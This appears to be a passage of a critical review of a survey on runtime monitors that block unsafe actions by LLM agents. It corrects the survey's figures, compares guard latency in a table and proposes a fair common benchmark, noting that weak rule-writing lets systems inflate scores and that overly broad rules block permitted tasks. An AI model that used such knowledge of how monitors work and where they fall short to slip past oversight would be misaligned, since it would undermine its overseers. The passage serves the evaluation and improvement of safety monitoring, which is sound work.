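An earlier version of the survey by Dantas and colleagues stated that runtime monitoring reduces unsafe actions by 40% to 65% in controlled settings. The current version drops this range and reports a single reduction of 65.37%, from ProbGuard's household tests, with the task completion rate staying at 80.4%.

Both percentages are relative to the agent without a monitor. With ProbGuard, the agent completed fewer than half of its tasks, not four-fifths as the survey's wording suggests.

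Dantas and colleagues rate nine main claims in the field by the strength of the evidence. Seven get the lowest rating, "very low". One of these is the claim that temporal-logic enforcement achieves 100% compliance in closed domains. Dantas and colleagues cite small samples, narrow simulated tasks and a lack of independent replication.

### Delay per check and per task

The survey also compares how the computation needed for checking grows. An automaton-based monitor does a constant amount of work per action, however long the run. Proving in advance that a whole plan satisfies an LTL formula can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula, and the study the survey cites handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. Another system checked workflows with up to 5,000 steps in under a second, but only workflows that a developer had fixed beforehand. Checking several agents is harder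 still because the checker has to account for how their actions can combine.

Dantas and colleagues use AgentSpec as their example of constant-time enforcement. But AgentSpec runs Python functions, and a function that searches the whole history will take longer as the run grows.

A fast check doesn't guarantee a fast task. AgentSpec's predicates took under 3 milliseconds in its developers' tests. But when Kamath and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 76 seconds longer on average than without a guard:

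| Guard | Ordinary task | Adversarial task | Peak GPU memory, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 s | 28 s | 67.7 GB |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 25 s | 67.7 GB |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 50 s | 69.7 GB |
| DynaGuard | 494 s | 44 s | 81.4 GB |

AgentSpec presumably takes longer mostly because the language model takes more steps, after a block or because the agent gets further with its task. DynaGuard needs more memory because it runs a second language model. The survey lists Agent-C's overhead as "not quantified" and states that no study reports the effect on the time per task, but the Agent-C paper reports both.

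Enforcement can also save time. *Soteria* reports that its monitor shortened runs with GPT-5.4-mini because early blocks spared the agent time-consuming attempts to recover from mistakes, and that the saving grew with task length. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, however, the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. That figure includes the planner, so it overstates the extra tokens due to enforcement alone.

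### What a fair common test would contain

For their results to be directly comparable, all the systems would have to guard the same agent, with the same model version, tools and retry limit. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) does this for robots. It plugs each guardrail into the same agent and measures how many unsafe runs pass without intervention, how many safe instructions the guardrail wrongly stops, how many safe tasks the agent completes and how much longer it takes.

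For temporal rules, the test would also have to control how teams write them. Each team could receive the same policy document and a fixed number of hours, and submit its rules before seeing the tasks. People outside the teams would then judge the traces against the written policy. Otherwise a system could score 100% by enforcing and checking only the easy rules.

Dantas and colleagues propose reporting three results together: the share of safety requirements that the rule language can express, the rate of safe success, and the delay. A buyer would set a minimum for the share and a maximum for the delay, then choose the system with the highest rate of safe success. They note that no study in their survey reports all three consistently on the same tasks.

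Safe success alone wouldn't show why tasks fail. The test should therefore run every task several times with and without the monitor, to separate tasks lost to the monitor from chance failures, and record what the agent does after each block. It should also include pairs of tasks that differ only in the fact that makes one of them forbidden, such as a refund to the customer's own gift card and one to a stranger's. These pairs would show whether the monitor's rule is so broad that it blocks both tasks, or whether it misses the violation and allows both.
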